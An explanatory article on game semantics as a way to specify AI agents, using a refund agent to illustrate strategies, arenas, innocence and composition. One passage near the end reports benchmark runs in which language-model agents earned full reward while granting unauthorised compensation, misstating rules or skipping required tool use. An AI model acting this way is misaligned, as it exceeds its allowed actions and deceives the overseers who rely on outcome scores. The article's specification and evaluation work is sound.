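# Game Semantics as a Way to Specify How an Agent Interacts with Its Environment

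## What is game semantics, and what would it specify about an agent?

Game semantics is a branch of theoretical computer science that describes a program by the exchanges it can have with its surroundings. The surroundings make a request, the program replies or asks for something it needs, and the surroundings respond. Researchers developed the method in the 1990s to give precise meanings to programming languages. *Game Semantics* (Ghica, 2018) explains it as interpreting a piece of program text as an interaction between that text and its context, the larger program around it. An AI agent is also a program that interacts with its surroundings by reading requests, calling tools and acting on the results, so it is reasonable to ask whether the same mathematics could state what an agent may and must do.

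Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle its refunds, and wants to specify beforehand which behaviours it will accept. It cannot list every situation, because customers interrupt, change their minds and ask questions nobody foresaw. A table of inputs and correct outputs does not help much either, because the agent does not take one input and return one output. Samson Abramsky, one of the founders of game semantics, makes the same point about software in general in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017). He argues that people run browsers, operating systems and communication protocols for their behaviour, and that no mathematical function adequately describes that purpose. The shop needs a specification of the agent's side of the exchange that holds whatever the customer does.

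Such a statement is a specification, meaning a description of which behaviours are acceptable. The implementation is what runs, here a model, its instructions and the code that connects it to the shop's systems. Many implementations can meet one specification.

### The refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent can exchange only the following messages.

| Side | Move | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | refund | A customer asks for a refund |
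| Environment | amount? | The customer asks how much it will be |
| Environment | yes / no | The customer approves or declines |
| Environment | ok | The payment service reports success |
| Agent | confirm | The agent asks the customer to approve the refund |
| Agent | 20 (or another sum) | The agent states the amount |
| Agent | pay(20) (or another sum) | The agent orders the payment |
| Agent | done | The agent closes the request |

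A typical exchange is the sequence refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20), ok, done. The customer asks for a refund, and the agent asks for approval before doing anything. The customer doesn't know the amount yet, so they ask for it before answering. The agent says 20, and the customer says yes, which answers the earlier "confirm". The agent then orders a payment of 20, the payment service reports success, and the agent closes the original refund request.

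The environment here consists of a customer and a payment service, treated as one side, as is standard practice. In *Semantics of Interaction*, Abramsky (2018) holds that two-person games seem adequate for interaction among many parties, much as a function of several arguments can become a function of one argument that bundles them. He adds that the division between agent and environment depends on the point of view. For the payment service, the agent is part of the environment.

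### Games, plays and strategies

In Abramsky's games, Player represents the system and Opponent represents everything else. A game is a triple G = (M, λ, P), where M is the set of moves, λ labels each move as Player's or Opponent's, and P is the set of legal sequences of moves. In a legal sequence, Opponent goes first and the sides alternate. P must also be closed under prefixes, so every initial part of a legal sequence is legal too. A play is one legal sequence and records an interaction so far.

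By convention, Opponent always starts, which avoids some technical trouble and restricts an agent designer little. An agent that runs every morning to look for overdue refunds fits the format if the tick of the clock counts as an Opponent move. Strict alternation is a bigger problem, since customers sometimes send two messages in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* reports that Abramsky later let the players act asynchronously, which departs from the usual format of logical games.

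In the refund game, every legal play starts with "refund", and any play that ends does so with "done". An answer must reply to the latest open question, and the customer can ask "amount?" only while "confirm" is the latest open question. On its turn, the agent may also ask "confirm" or call pay with any sum. These rules cover only the order of messages and do not require approval.

A strategy is a rule that fixes how Player answers Opponent. Formally it is a set σ of plays, each ending with a Player move, that satisfies three conditions:

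- σ contains the empty play;
- if σ contains a play sab, where a is an Opponent move and b is Player's reply, then it also contains s;
- if σ contains both sab and sac, then b = c.

"sab is in σ" means that after the exchange s, if the environment does a, the agent responds with b. A strategy covers a whole series of stimuli, and each response can depend on everything that came before, whereas an ordinary table of stimuli and responses covers only a single stimulus. Abramsky's slogan is that strategies are "(partial) functions extended in time".

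Abramsky's smallest example is the game for a truth value. Opponent asks for the value, and Player may answer true or false. Player has exactly three strategies: always answer true, always answer false, or never answer, which models a program that hangs. Abramsky writes that "games classify behaviours", whereas in older semantics a type such as "truth value" sorts values.

A sensible strategy for the refund agent answers "refund" with "confirm" and answers "amount?" with 20. After a yes it pays 20 if it has already named that figure. It closes the request after a no, and again after the payment service's ok. Written out as a set, the strategy begins:

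- the empty play
- refund, confirm
- refund, confirm, no, done
- refund, confirm, yes, done
- refund, confirm, amount?, 20
- refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20)
- refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20), ok, done

The full set of plays is infinite because a customer can ask "amount?" any number of times before deciding. The rule that generates the set still fits in a few lines, and it gives the agent a reply to every legal move by the customer. In the fourth play, the customer says yes without having asked for the amount, and this agent closes the request. That is poor service, but no money moves without informed approval.

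The condition that b = c makes a strategy deterministic, so the same history always gets the same reply. An agent built on a language model usually violates this condition because such models sample their replies from a distribution. That doesn't rule out game semantics, since Abramsky lists game models for nondeterministic and probabilistic programs among the field's later developments. But a designer who uses the textbook definition for a language-model agent has to drop or replace the condition first.

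### Legal plays and acceptable plays

Under the shop's rule, its agent may pay only an amount that it has disclosed and the customer has approved. A play satisfies this rule if every pay(n) has an earlier yes and the last sum the agent named before that yes is n.

The play `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(200), ok, done` is legal because the sides alternate, every answer replies to the right question, and the payment service accepts any sum. But it breaks the rule because the customer approved 20 and the agent paid 200. The play `refund, confirm, yes, pay(20), ok, done` also breaks the rule because the customer approved without hearing the amount.

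Plays that break the rule should stay in the game, at least when the payment service really does accept any sum. Without them, the model could not describe an agent that pays 200, which is the failure the shop is worried about. It is better for the game to record what the interface makes possible and for the specification to pick out the acceptable strategies. A strategy passes if every play in it obeys the rule. Since a strategy includes the agent's replies to all the different things a customer might say, it fails if even one possible conversation leads to pay(200), even if no customer has had that conversation yet.

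Stating the rule this way also shows what the plain English leaves out. An agent that gets its yes, pays 20, receives ok and then pays 20 again has obeyed the rule as worded. If the shop means one payment per approval, it has to say so. A strategy that never replies to anybody obeys the rule too, because it never pays. Rules about what the agent may do are therefore not enough, and the shop must add rules about what it must do. No rule in this game can require that 20 be the correct refund unless the designer adds a move for looking up the customer's order.

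Who made each move matters as much as the order of the moves. In *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages*, Jürjens (1999) points out that game models, unlike most other models of processes, explicitly separate the system from its environment. He quotes Tony Hoare, who designed the process notation CSP, arguing that there is no need to distinguish events an object initiates from events that come from outside it, and that ignoring the difference simplifies the theory. That may be right for a vending machine, but the refund agent needs the distinction because the approval has to come from the customer. Unless the log records who made each move, "20, yes, pay(20)" looks the same whether the customer typed the yes or the agent made it up.

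### Game theory and the games of logicians

Unlike game theory, the definitions above include no payoffs or equilibrium, and they don't assume that either side is rational. An economist would ask whether a customer has an incentive to claim refunds dishonestly. Game semantics instead describes how the agent replies to whatever the customer does. Ghica calls the connection between the two fields "neither direct nor immediate", and suggests that anyone who insists on an analogy should think of Nim, where the last player able to move wins. He also warns against reading hostility into the name Opponent, which is a historical accident.

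Game semantics is more closely related to logic, which is where the names come from. Logicians had been using two-player games to explain truth and proof since the late 1950s. In Jaakko Hintikka's game for a sentence such as "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", one player picks an x and the other looks for a y to match it. The sentence is true exactly when the second player has a winning strategy, one that wins whatever the first player picks. In Paul Lorenzen's games, which are about proof, a Proponent asserts a formula and an Opponent attacks it. The Proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is a theorem of intuitionistic logic, the stricter logic in which a proof that something exists must produce an example.

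Jürjens uses the formula "A implies A" to show how close Lorenzen's games are to programs. The Proponent asserts the formula and the Opponent attacks it. The Proponent responds by challenging the premise A, which the Opponent can defend only by asserting A. That entitles the Proponent to assert A as well, and the Proponent wins. The same exchange can be read as a running program. The environment requests a function's output, the function requests its input, the environment supplies a value, and the function returns that value, so the proof corresponds to the identity function.

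Game semantics differs from the earlier games in logic in two ways. First, a logician wants to know whether any winning strategy exists, since one is enough to establish the theorem. In the semantics of programs, most types have many strategies, and even a program that hangs has one, so the question is which strategy a given program follows. Second, game semantics is compositional, meaning that one can compute the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. Abramsky regards this as the feature that most clearly separates it from the earlier games. The central operation of game semantics combines two strategies so that each becomes part of the other's environment.

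Abramsky (2016), in *Information, Processes and Games*, models agents as strategies and still uses winning as a notion of correctness. A winning strategy is certain to reach a successful outcome however the environment behaves. The shop's rule fits this definition if a play counts as a success for the agent when every payment in it had informed approval. The designer defines success in this sense, without reference to what the agent wants.

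### A short history

The idea of a program in dialogue with its environment predates game semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) traces it to a 1975 paper by Robin Milner, who described a "computing agent" whose inputs and outputs are enquiries and responses. In 1992 Andreas Blass published a game model of linear logic, a logic that keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption. As Jürjens notes, composition in Blass's model was not associative, so the result of composing three strategies could depend on which two were composed first. Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan, and independently Martin Hyland and Luke Ong, began work in 1992 that led to models without this defect. Game semantics reached programming languages in 1993, when Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria (*Full Abstraction for PCF*, 2000), Hyland and Ong, and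 Hanno Nickau separately built game models of PCF, a small functional language that had lacked a satisfactory account of when two of its programs behave alike. Game models of languages with memory, exceptions and concurrency followed.

### Existing work on AI agents

Very little of this work concerns AI agents, and searches of the preprint literature and the wider web up to late 2026 found no developed proposal to specify them with game semantics. Research on game semantics continues, but mostly on programs and proofs. *Inferentialist Game Semantics (Extended Abstract)* (2026), for instance, uses plays between a Proponent and an Opponent to study what makes a proof a justification. Any claim about what the method would do for a refund agent is therefore an inference from results in those areas.

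The nearest thing to a precedent is computability logic, which Giorgi Japaridze developed as a logic of tasks. *A survey of computability logic* (2016) presents games as the natural model of an agent's interaction with the world. A task counts as computable if some machine can win the corresponding game against every possible environment, be it "a capricious user, the blind forces of nature, or the devil himself". The formulas specify whether the machine or the environment makes each choice. In an example from *Towards Distributed Logic Programming based on Computability Logic* (2019), one connective between "green" and "red" means that the machine must pick a colour, and its dual means that the environment must. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025) reports Japaridze's 2001 suggestion that such a logic could replace the planning logics used in AI. Most of those logics assume a planner with complete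 knowledge, but a real planner learns some facts only from how the environment reacts to its actions. The refund agent, for example, can find out whether the customer approves only by asking. These works apply the logic to planning and programming, whereas the shop needs to judge an agent that somebody else has trained.

AI researchers also use a different kind of game between an agent and its environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a game on a finite set of states, some belonging to the agent and some to an environment treated as adversarial, and the two sides choose transitions between states. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) uses a similar game for a robot that shares its surroundings with fish, and gives each transition several weights so that the robot can pursue several objectives. These games suit problems where the designer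 can specify the states and transitions in advance, including the environment's. The refund game requires only a list of the messages that can cross the interface and the order in which they may come, so the designer doesn't have to model the customer's states.

Reinforcement-learning theory comes closer in one respect, the symmetry between agent and environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines both in terms of an interface, which is a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, just as Player and Opponent can be swapped in game semantics. But the interface allows any alternating sequence of actions and observations as a history. It has no counterpart to the set P, so it can't specify that "ok" can arrive only after a payment order.

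## How does a game describe calls that nest inside other calls?

In the typical refund, the customer asks "amount?" before answering "confirm", so the customer's call to the agent is nested inside the agent's call to the customer. Programmers call this a callback. It is a case of higher-order interaction, in which the two sides pass each other things that can themselves be called, such as functions, callbacks or other agents. A set of legal sequences can include such exchanges, but it does not record which message belongs to which call. Game semantics records this with arenas and justification pointers.

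### Arenas

An arena specifies who makes each move and what has to come before it. Dixon, Lazić and colleagues (2021), in *Leafy automata for higher-order concurrency*, define it as a triple A = (M, λ, ⊢). M is the set of moves. The function λ gives each move two labels, one for its side (Opponent or Player, also known as its polarity) and one for its kind (question or answer). The relation ⊢ is enabling, and m ⊢ n means that m can make n possible. Three conditions hold:

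- a move that nothing enables is an Opponent question, and counts as initial;
- if m ⊢ n, then m and n belong to different sides;
- if m ⊢ n, then m is a question.

A question is roughly a call, and an answer is roughly a return. The refund arena looks like this:

| Move | Side | Kind | Enabling move |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | Environment | Question | none (initial) |
| confirm | Agent | Question | refund |
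| amount? | Environment | Question | confirm |
| 20 (or another sum) | Agent | Answer | amount? |
| yes / no | Environment | Answer | confirm |
| pay(20) (or another sum) | Agent | Question | refund |
| ok | Environment | Answer | pay |
| done | Agent | Answer | refund |

In a play, every move except an initial one has a justification pointer to an earlier move that enables it. In the typical refund, "20" points to "amount?", "yes" points to "confirm", and "done" points back to "refund".

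The refund game as first described also had a set P of legal sequences. *Innocent game semantics* (Harmer, 2006) drops that set and uses only arenas, so any restriction on behaviour becomes an explicit condition on strategies.

### Building games out of smaller games

The tensor product A ⊗ B lets the two sides play A and B in parallel. An alternating sequence of moves from A and B is legal if its A-moves form a legal play of A and its B-moves form a legal play of B. Abramsky proves that only Opponent can switch between the two games. Opponent moves first in both. After Opponent moves in A, it is Player's turn in A but still Opponent's turn in B, so Player can only reply in A. For example, suppose A and B are an agent's conversations with two customers, Ann and Ben, where the agent is Player and the customers are Opponent. The customers decide which conversation moves forward, and the agent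 can't respond to Ann's message by writing to Ben.

Linear implication, A ⊸ B, describes a system that provides B and may use A once to do so. The definition is the same except that the labels in A are swapped, because the system using A acts as A's environment. The first move must be in B, and only Player can switch between A and B. Abramsky illustrates the swap with a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters, as Black against Short and as White against Kasparov. Short opens, the novice plays Short's move against Kasparov, then plays Kasparov's reply against Short, and so on. If one grandmaster beats the novice, the novice beats the other. An agent that only forwards messages between a customer and another refund service follows this "copy-cat" strategy.

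The exponential !A supplies as many copies of A as its user wants. In *Disentangling Parallelism and Interference in Game Semantics* (Castellan and Clairambault, 2021), each move of !A is a pair (i, a), where a is a move of A and i is the copy's number. The ordinary function type A → B is then !A ⊸ B, which describes a system that can use A any number of times.

The exponential affects whether an agent can exploit the loophole in the shop's rule and pay twice on one approval. If the payment tool has the form !A, the agent can call it repeatedly. Without the "!", the agent can pay at most once per request. The designer should leave out the "!" only if the payment service really rejects a second order.

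These constructions and the product ×, which puts two tools side by side, yield the refund arena, whose type is ((sum → approval) × payment) → request. On this reading, the customer supplies a function from sums to approvals, "confirm" is the agent's call to that function, and "amount?" is the function's request for its input.

### A play for f(3) + 1

The term λf. f(3) + 1 takes a function f on the natural numbers and returns f(3) + 1. The environment supplies f, so it also makes f's moves. Suppose f doubles its input.

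| Step | Who moves | Move | Points to | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | result? | none | It wants the value of the whole term |
| 2 | Term | output of f? | 1 | It needs f(3) before it can add 1 |
| 3 | Environment | input of f? | 2 | Doubling needs a number to double |
| 4 | Term | 3 | 3 | The term applies f to 3 |
| 5 | Environment | 6 | 2 | f returns its output |
| 6 | Term | 7 | 1 | The term adds 1 and returns |

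If f were the constant function 6, the environment would skip steps 3 and 4 and answer 6 at once. The term's strategy covers both cases. In their tutorial chapter *Game Semantics*, Abramsky and McCusker make the same point about a function of two arguments, which may evaluate them in either order or ignore them. Curien (2022) draws such strategies in *Game semantics and friends* as trees that branch wherever the environment has a choice.

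The first five moves match the sequence refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes. The refund agent then makes one more call, to the payment service, before it returns.

### Why the pointers are necessary

In the play above, anyone could work out the pointers from the moves. The standard example where this fails is a pair of programs known as the Kierstead terms:

- K_x = λF. F(λx. F(λy. x))
- K_y = λF. F(λx. F(λy. y))

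Both call F, and both give F a function that calls F again. They differ only in whether the innermost function returns x or y. Each produces a play that begins as follows:

1. The environment asks for the result of the term.
2. The term asks for the output of F, pointing to move 1.
3. The environment, playing F, asks for the output of the function λx, pointing to move 2.
4. To compute that, the term asks for the output of F again, pointing to move 1.
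5. The environment asks for the output of λy, pointing to move 4.
6. The term asks for an input.

In K_x, move 6 is a request for x, the input of the outer function, so it points to move 3. In K_y, it is a request for y, so it points to move 5. The moves and their possible continuations are otherwise identical, so without pointers the model would give two different programs the same meaning. Castellan and Clairambault call it "surprisingly challenging" to find a context that separates them, but a variant of a test on Curien's slides does. If F(g) is the negation of g(g(true)), K_x returns false and K_y returns true.

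An agent could run into the same ambiguity. Suppose a database tool opens a customer's record, runs a handler that the agent supplies, and lets the handler ask whether that customer is a member. The agent opens Ann's record, its handler opens Ben's, and the inner handler asks "member?". A log that records only the messages doesn't show whether the handler asked about Ann or Ben.

Castellan and Clairambault note that such examples need a third-order type. Numbers have order zero, functions on numbers have order one, and a term that takes such a function has order two. The agent handling a single refund has order two, so its pointers are redundant.

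The Hyland–Ong style of game semantics uses pointers. The style of Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria instead numbers the copies of each repeated move, and treats strategies as equal if they differ only in the numbering. A strategy must also be uniform, so an agent may not treat copy 7 differently because of its number. The original PCF model in this style uses history-free strategies, in which each reply depends only on the last Opponent move. Castellan and Clairambault observe that a model can omit either pointers or copy numbers, but not both.

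### Two refunds at once

Pointers stop being redundant for the refund agent as soon as two requests overlap. Suppose the shop owes Ann 20 and Ben 200.

| Step | Side | Move | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | refund (Ann) | none |
| 2 | Agent | confirm | 1 |
| 3 | Environment | amount? | 2 |
| 4 | Agent | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | Environment | refund (Ben) | none |
| 6 | Agent | confirm | 5 |
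| 7 | Environment | amount? | 6 |
| 8 | Agent | 200 | 7 |
| 9 | Environment | yes | 2 or 6 |

If the yes points to step 2, Ann has approved 20. If it points to step 6, Ben has approved 200. The names in the table are only for the reader, so without the pointers the two cases are the same nine moves, and a deterministic agent would have to reply to both in the same way.

The shop's rule also needs the pointers. As worded, it checks a payment only against the last sum the agent named before the yes, so if Ann is the one who says yes, it accepts a payment of 200 and rejects the correct payment of 20. A payment pay(n) points to a refund request. Under a better rule, a "confirm" must point to that request, and a yes must answer that "confirm" before the payment. The sum n must be the last one the agent gave before that yes in reply to an "amount?" that points to the same "confirm".

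The interface has to include this information. Dixon and colleagues represent pointers by giving each question a fresh data value in a tree, directly below the value of the question that justified it. A shop's log could record the same information in two extra fields, one for each question's identifier and one for its parent's.

### Bracketing, visibility and innocence

Hyland and Ong, in *On full abstraction for PCF*, describe their games as dialogues that follow "Principles of Civil Conversation". Nobody asks a question unless the dialogue warrants it or answers one that nobody asked, and the last question asked is the first answered. Their players also act only on a part of the history, which they call the view. To compute Player's view of a play, start at the beginning and update it after each move:

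- after an initial move, the view is that move alone;
- after a Player move, add the move to the view;
- after an Opponent move that points to an earlier move m, go back to the view as it stood just after m and add the new move.

When Ann says yes at step 9, the agent's view consists of "refund" (step 1), "confirm" (step 2) and "yes" (step 9). It leaves out Ben's whole conversation. It also leaves out Ann's question about the amount and the agent's reply, because they fall between "confirm" and the "yes" that answers it.

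A strategy is **well-bracketed** if Player only answers the latest unanswered question in its view. The play `refund, confirm, amount?, done` breaks this condition because the agent answers the refund request with two questions still open. Programs do the same when they throw an exception. A well-bracketed agent can't abandon a customer's question, even if it suspects fraud. A shop that wants the agent to do so must drop the condition or add a suitable answer, such as "unavailable".

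**Visibility** requires every pointer from a Player move to lead to a move in the view. After Ann says yes, an agent that satisfies visibility can order a payment for Ann's request but not for Ben's. This prevents the mix-up in the example, but it also stops the agent from finishing a harmless exchange with Ben during Ann's turn.

A visible strategy σ is **innocent** if its replies depend only on the view. If σ contains sa, where a is Player's reply after s, and σ can also reach t with the same view as s, then σ contains ta. Innocence limits what a strategy can remember. Harmer gives an example of a program whose strategy is not innocent. The program passes a command to a function and returns the number of times the function ran it. An innocent strategy can't count those runs because they are no longer in the view when the program has to return.

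The sensible refund strategy described earlier is not innocent either. It replies to `refund, confirm, yes` with done and to `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes` with pay(20), although the view is the same in both cases. No innocent agent in this arena can obey the shop's rule and ever pay anybody. Each Opponent move in a view, apart from the first, points to the move just before it. Nothing can point to an answer, so the 20 is no longer in the view once the customer has replied. An innocent strategy contains the views of all its plays, so if it ever pays, it contains a play in which it breaks the rule by paying without having named a sum.

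The designer can fix this by changing the interface so that the agent's question includes the sum, as in "confirm(20)". The view after the yes is then refund, confirm(20), yes, which contains all the information an innocent agent needs.

A language model that rereads its whole transcript before each reply can use everything in it, so its strategy need not be innocent. A sub-agent that receives only the current chain of calls, in a fresh context each time, would come much closer to being innocent.

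### The semantic cube

These conditions correspond to features of programming languages. PCF has neither memory that a program can overwrite nor any way to jump out of a call. Its programs denote strategies that are innocent and well-bracketed. Abramsky proposed to explore other languages by relaxing the conditions one at a time, a programme known as the semantic cube. The part that covers state and control is really a square:

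| Conditions on the strategy | Language | What an agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent and well-bracketed | PCF | (starting point) |
| Innocent | PCF with control | It can abandon open calls |
| Visible and well-bracketed | PCF with state | It can remember sums, counts and flags |
| Visible | PCF with state and control | Both of these |

Castellan and Clairambault credit the result for control to Laird, the one for state to Abramsky and McCusker, and the one for both together to Murawski. All four are full abstraction results, meaning roughly that the model and the language distinguish the same programs. Dropping visibility captures programs that can store functions as well as plain data, according to Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel (2019) in *Thin Games with Symmetry and Concurrent Hyland-Ong Games*. An agent of this kind could keep a callback from one customer's conversation and use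 it in another's.

Any visible, well-bracketed strategy on a type of the language with state is equivalent to an innocent strategy, the kind used for the language without state, connected to a single memory cell. In the proof, the cell stores an encoding of the entire history. Before each move, the innocent strategy reads the history, computes the original strategy's next move, writes the updated history back and makes the move. The refund agent needs much less memory. If it handles one customer at a time, it only needs to store the last sum it disclosed.

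The conditions concern only behaviour, so an agent may keep a large database and still be innocent if its replies never depend on anything outside the view. Castellan and Clairambault also describe a result about programs that use both state and control. If such a program is equivalent to one that uses only state and to one that uses only control, then it is equivalent to one that uses neither, written in a version of PCF that allows infinite terms.

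All of this assumes deterministic strategies, which language-model agents usually don't follow. Innocence long had no definition for random or nondeterministic programs, because the standard models of their languages relied on state. Two groups proposed notions of nondeterministic innocence in 2014 and 2015, and both approaches also handle probability.

### Calls that run in parallel

Once a model gives up strict alternation, bracketing needs a new definition, because the latest open question may belong to somebody else's conversation. Dixon and colleagues use a model of a concurrent language in which every play satisfies two rules:

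- FORK: a move may point to a question only while that question is still open;
- WAIT: a side may answer a question only after all the questions that point to it have answers.

In the refund game, FORK forbids the customer from asking "amount?" in response to a "confirm" they have already answered with "yes". WAIT forbids the agent from saying "done" while the payment service is still working.

Messages can also arrive late, so Castellan and Clairambault require strategies to be courteous. If an agent's message comes just before another message that doesn't depend on it, the strategy must also contain the play with the two in the opposite order. This affects disclosure, because the yes depends on "confirm" but not on 20. Courtesy alone would add the play `refund, confirm, amount?, yes, 20, pay(20), ok, done`, in which the customer approves before the sum arrives. WAIT excludes that play,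 but only if the customer follows WAIT. The problem doesn't arise with "confirm(20)", because the yes then depends on the message that contains the sum.

Innocence is harder to adapt. A parallel program may call f(true) and f(false) at the same time without using any memory. In both calls f asks for its input, and the two requests have the same view but get different replies, which ordinary innocence forbids. Castellan and Clairambault solve this by representing a strategy as a single structure of events, which records what causes what and where the execution branches. On these structures they define parallel innocence, which rules out interference (shared memory and semaphores), and sequentiality, which rules out parallelism. Each combination gives a full abstraction result:

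| Conditions | Language |
|---|---|
| Parallel innocence and sequentiality | PCF |
| Sequentiality | PCF with interference |
| Parallel innocence | PCF with parallelism |
| Neither | PCF with both |

Three of the four are classic results, and the one for PCF with parallelism is a variation on a 2015 result by the same two researchers and Winskel. The four used quite different technical settings, and the 2021 paper brings them into one model.

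If the agent handles Ann and Ben in parallel, parallel innocence would prevent Ann's refund from affecting Ben's through anything the agent stores. That would help privacy, but it wouldn't work for a shop that caps its total refunds for the day, because whether Ben gets his 200 depends on how much the agent has already paid Ann.

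## What happens when two strategies are joined?

So far the customer has answered the refund agent's questions in person. Suppose the customer now leaves this to an approval agent, which asks for the amount and answers yes if it is at most 50 and no if it is higher. The shop has descriptions of both agents and wants to know what they will do together. Game semantics computes this by composition, in which the two strategies play against each other and a step called hiding then deletes the moves they exchanged.

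### Interaction and hiding

Let σ be a strategy on A ⊸ B, so that it provides B and may use A, and let τ be a strategy on B ⊸ C. They meet in B, where every Player move by one of them is an Opponent move for the other. Abramsky defines the composite σ;τ in two steps:

- σ ∥ τ = { s ∈ (M_A + M_B + M_C)* | s↾A,B ∈ σ and s↾B,C ∈ τ }
- σ;τ = { s↾A,C | s ∈ σ ∥ τ }

The notation s↾A,B means the sequence s with every move outside A and B deleted. The first line defines the set of full interactions, the sequences that give a play of σ when one deletes the C-moves and a play of τ when one deletes the A-moves. The second line deletes the B-moves from these sequences.

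In the example, σ is the approval agent and τ is the refund agent. B contains "confirm", "amount?", the sums, "yes" and "no". C contains "refund", the payment orders, "ok" and "done". A is empty because the approval agent consults nobody.

| Step | Move | Who makes it | Game | After hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | Customer | C | refund |
| 2 | confirm | Refund agent | B | (deleted) |
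| 3 | amount? | Approval agent | B | (deleted) |
| 4 | 20 | Refund agent | B | (deleted) |
| 5 | yes | Approval agent | B | (deleted) |
| 6 | pay(20) | Refund agent | C | pay(20) |
| 7 | ok | Payment service | C | ok |
| 8 | done | Refund agent | C | done |

The outer play is `refund, pay(20), ok, done`. Only the first and last moves are visible to the customer, and only the middle two are visible to the payment service. For a single request, the composite strategy consists of this play, its first half `refund, pay(20)`, and the empty play.

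With deterministic strategies, the environment's move determines every move up to the next visible reply. If the refund agent replies in C, that is the pair's reply. If it replies in B, the approval agent responds, and they alternate until one of them makes an outside move. Each outer play therefore comes from exactly one full interaction, which is Abramsky's covering lemma. An auditor can reconstruct the deleted conversation from the outer log, but only if they also have both strategies.

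### The laws of composition

Composition is associative, so (σ;τ);υ = σ;(τ;υ). *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (Abramsky and Jagadeesan, 2013) proves this by showing that both sides equal a third set, whose definition does not depend on how the strategies are grouped. The definition starts with the sequences of moves from all four games A, B, C and D in which consecutive moves belong to the same game or to neighbouring ones. It keeps the sequences that restrict to a play of each of the three strategies, then deletes every move outside A and D.

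Suppose the shop adds a front-desk agent that takes general enquiries and calls the refund agent when needed. An engineer can join the refund agent to either the approval agent or the front-desk agent first, then add the remaining one. Both orders produce the same strategy because composition is associative. Associativity allows only this regrouping, not swapping the agents' positions.

Composition is not associative in Blass's model because of a special case in its rules. When Player is due to open in two games at once, Player makes both opening moves simultaneously. Abramsky and Jagadeesan use this rule to build a counterexample with three strategies on four tiny games. One way of grouping the strategies gives a composite that plays only in the first game, while the other gives a composite that plays only in the last.

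The second law concerns copycat, the forwarding strategy from the chess example. Formally, it is the set

id_A = { s ∈ P_{A⊸A} of even length | t↾A₁ = t↾A₂ for every even-length prefix t of s }

where A₁ and A₂ are the two copies of A. Composing any strategy with copycat gives the same strategy back. A relay that passes messages faithfully between the approval agent and the refund agent therefore leaves the pair's behaviour unchanged.

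Late messages are the reason for requiring courtesy, and they affect this law too. In *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (2016), copycat forwards messages asynchronously, and a behaviour counts as a strategy only if composing it with copycat leaves it unchanged. An agent that relies on its messages to Ann and Ben arriving in order therefore does not count as a strategy.

Replacing one implementation with another requires neither law. Composition depends only on the strategies, so two implementations with the same strategy give the same composite in every system. If the shop has verified a system containing one refund agent, it can install another with an identical strategy and the verification still holds. However, two language models will rarely have identical strategies. It is more useful to be able to install a new agent that merely meets every requirement the old one met, and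 this requires the notion of refinement.

Joining two strategies assumes that both parts are described in the same kind of model. Koenig (2022), in *Grounding Game Semantics in Categorical Algebra*, explains why this is hard even for conventional software. Researchers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and processor designs, but they usually tailor the model to the component, so the proofs do not fit together. Koenig proposes a hierarchy of common models into which the specialised ones can be embedded, using games to describe the interfaces.

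### A rule that hiding removes

Under the shop's rule, every payment needs an earlier yes for the same sum. The outer play `refund, pay(20), ok, done` contains no yes, so it breaks the rule as worded, even though the refund agent behaved correctly.

Suppose a careless refund agent answers "refund" with pay(20) at once and never asks for approval. Joined to the same approval agent, it produces the same three outer plays as the careful agent does. The careful pair and the careless pair are then the same strategy, so no condition on the outer strategy, however it is worded, can accept one and reject the other.

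The shop can still check the refund agent before composition, against every sequence of approval moves it could receive. That check remains valid if the customer changes approval agents. Alternatively, the shop can check the full interactions in σ ∥ τ, which requires a log that keeps the internal moves.

The same loss occurs in ordinary programs. In *Dynamic Game Semantics*, Yamada and Abramsky (2016) compare a program that adds one and then doubles with a program that doubles and then adds one twice. Both turn n into 2n + 2, and conventional game semantics gives them the same strategy because hiding deletes the intermediate steps. Yamada and Abramsky instead keep the internal moves and add a separate hiding operation that removes them one stage at a time, matching the steps in which the program runs. As a result, the usual equations between composites hold only up to an equivalence that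 disregards internal moves. That may be an acceptable trade-off for an agent whose procedure matters as much as its result.

Evaluations of language-model agents similarly miss intermediate steps when they score only outcomes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) points out that the benchmark τ² checks the final state of a database and the agent's final communication, but not required steps such as confirmations. The paper's checker, AgentPex, found violations in runs with a perfect score, including 11 instances where the agent did arithmetic in its text when the rules required a calculator tool.

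*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline-service runs by GPT-5 that earned full reward but that a language-model judge had flagged for procedural violations. On inspection, 30 of the runs contained real violations, including unauthorised compensation and misstated cancellation rules. Because the sample contains only flagged runs, it doesn't show how often successful runs in general contain violations. The scoring left out moves that could have been logged, whereas hiding removes moves from the model altogether.

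### Agents that reply to each other for ever

Abramsky calls a strategy σ total if it has a reply to every legal Opponent move. In symbols, if s ∈ σ and sa is legal, then there is a b with sab ∈ σ. The composite of two total strategies may not be total, so joining two agents that always reply can produce one that sometimes doesn't.

Suppose the approval agent asks "amount?" again every time it receives a sum, and the refund agent always answers 20. The interaction runs `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, amount?, 20, ...` and never leaves B. Both agents always reply, but the customer who typed "refund" gets no answer. The composite strategy contains only the empty play, like the strategy for a program that hangs. In the process notation CSP, this is called infinite chattering.

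Abramsky's remedy is to decide who wins each infinite play. A game A gets a set W_A of infinite plays that count as wins for Player, and a strategy is winning if it is total and every infinite play that follows it belongs to that set. These wins are a form of correctness and carry no payoffs, so the composition of games with payoffs is a separate matter. For A ⊸ B, Player wins an infinite play s under this condition:

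if s↾A is finite or belongs to W_A, then s↾B belongs to W_B.

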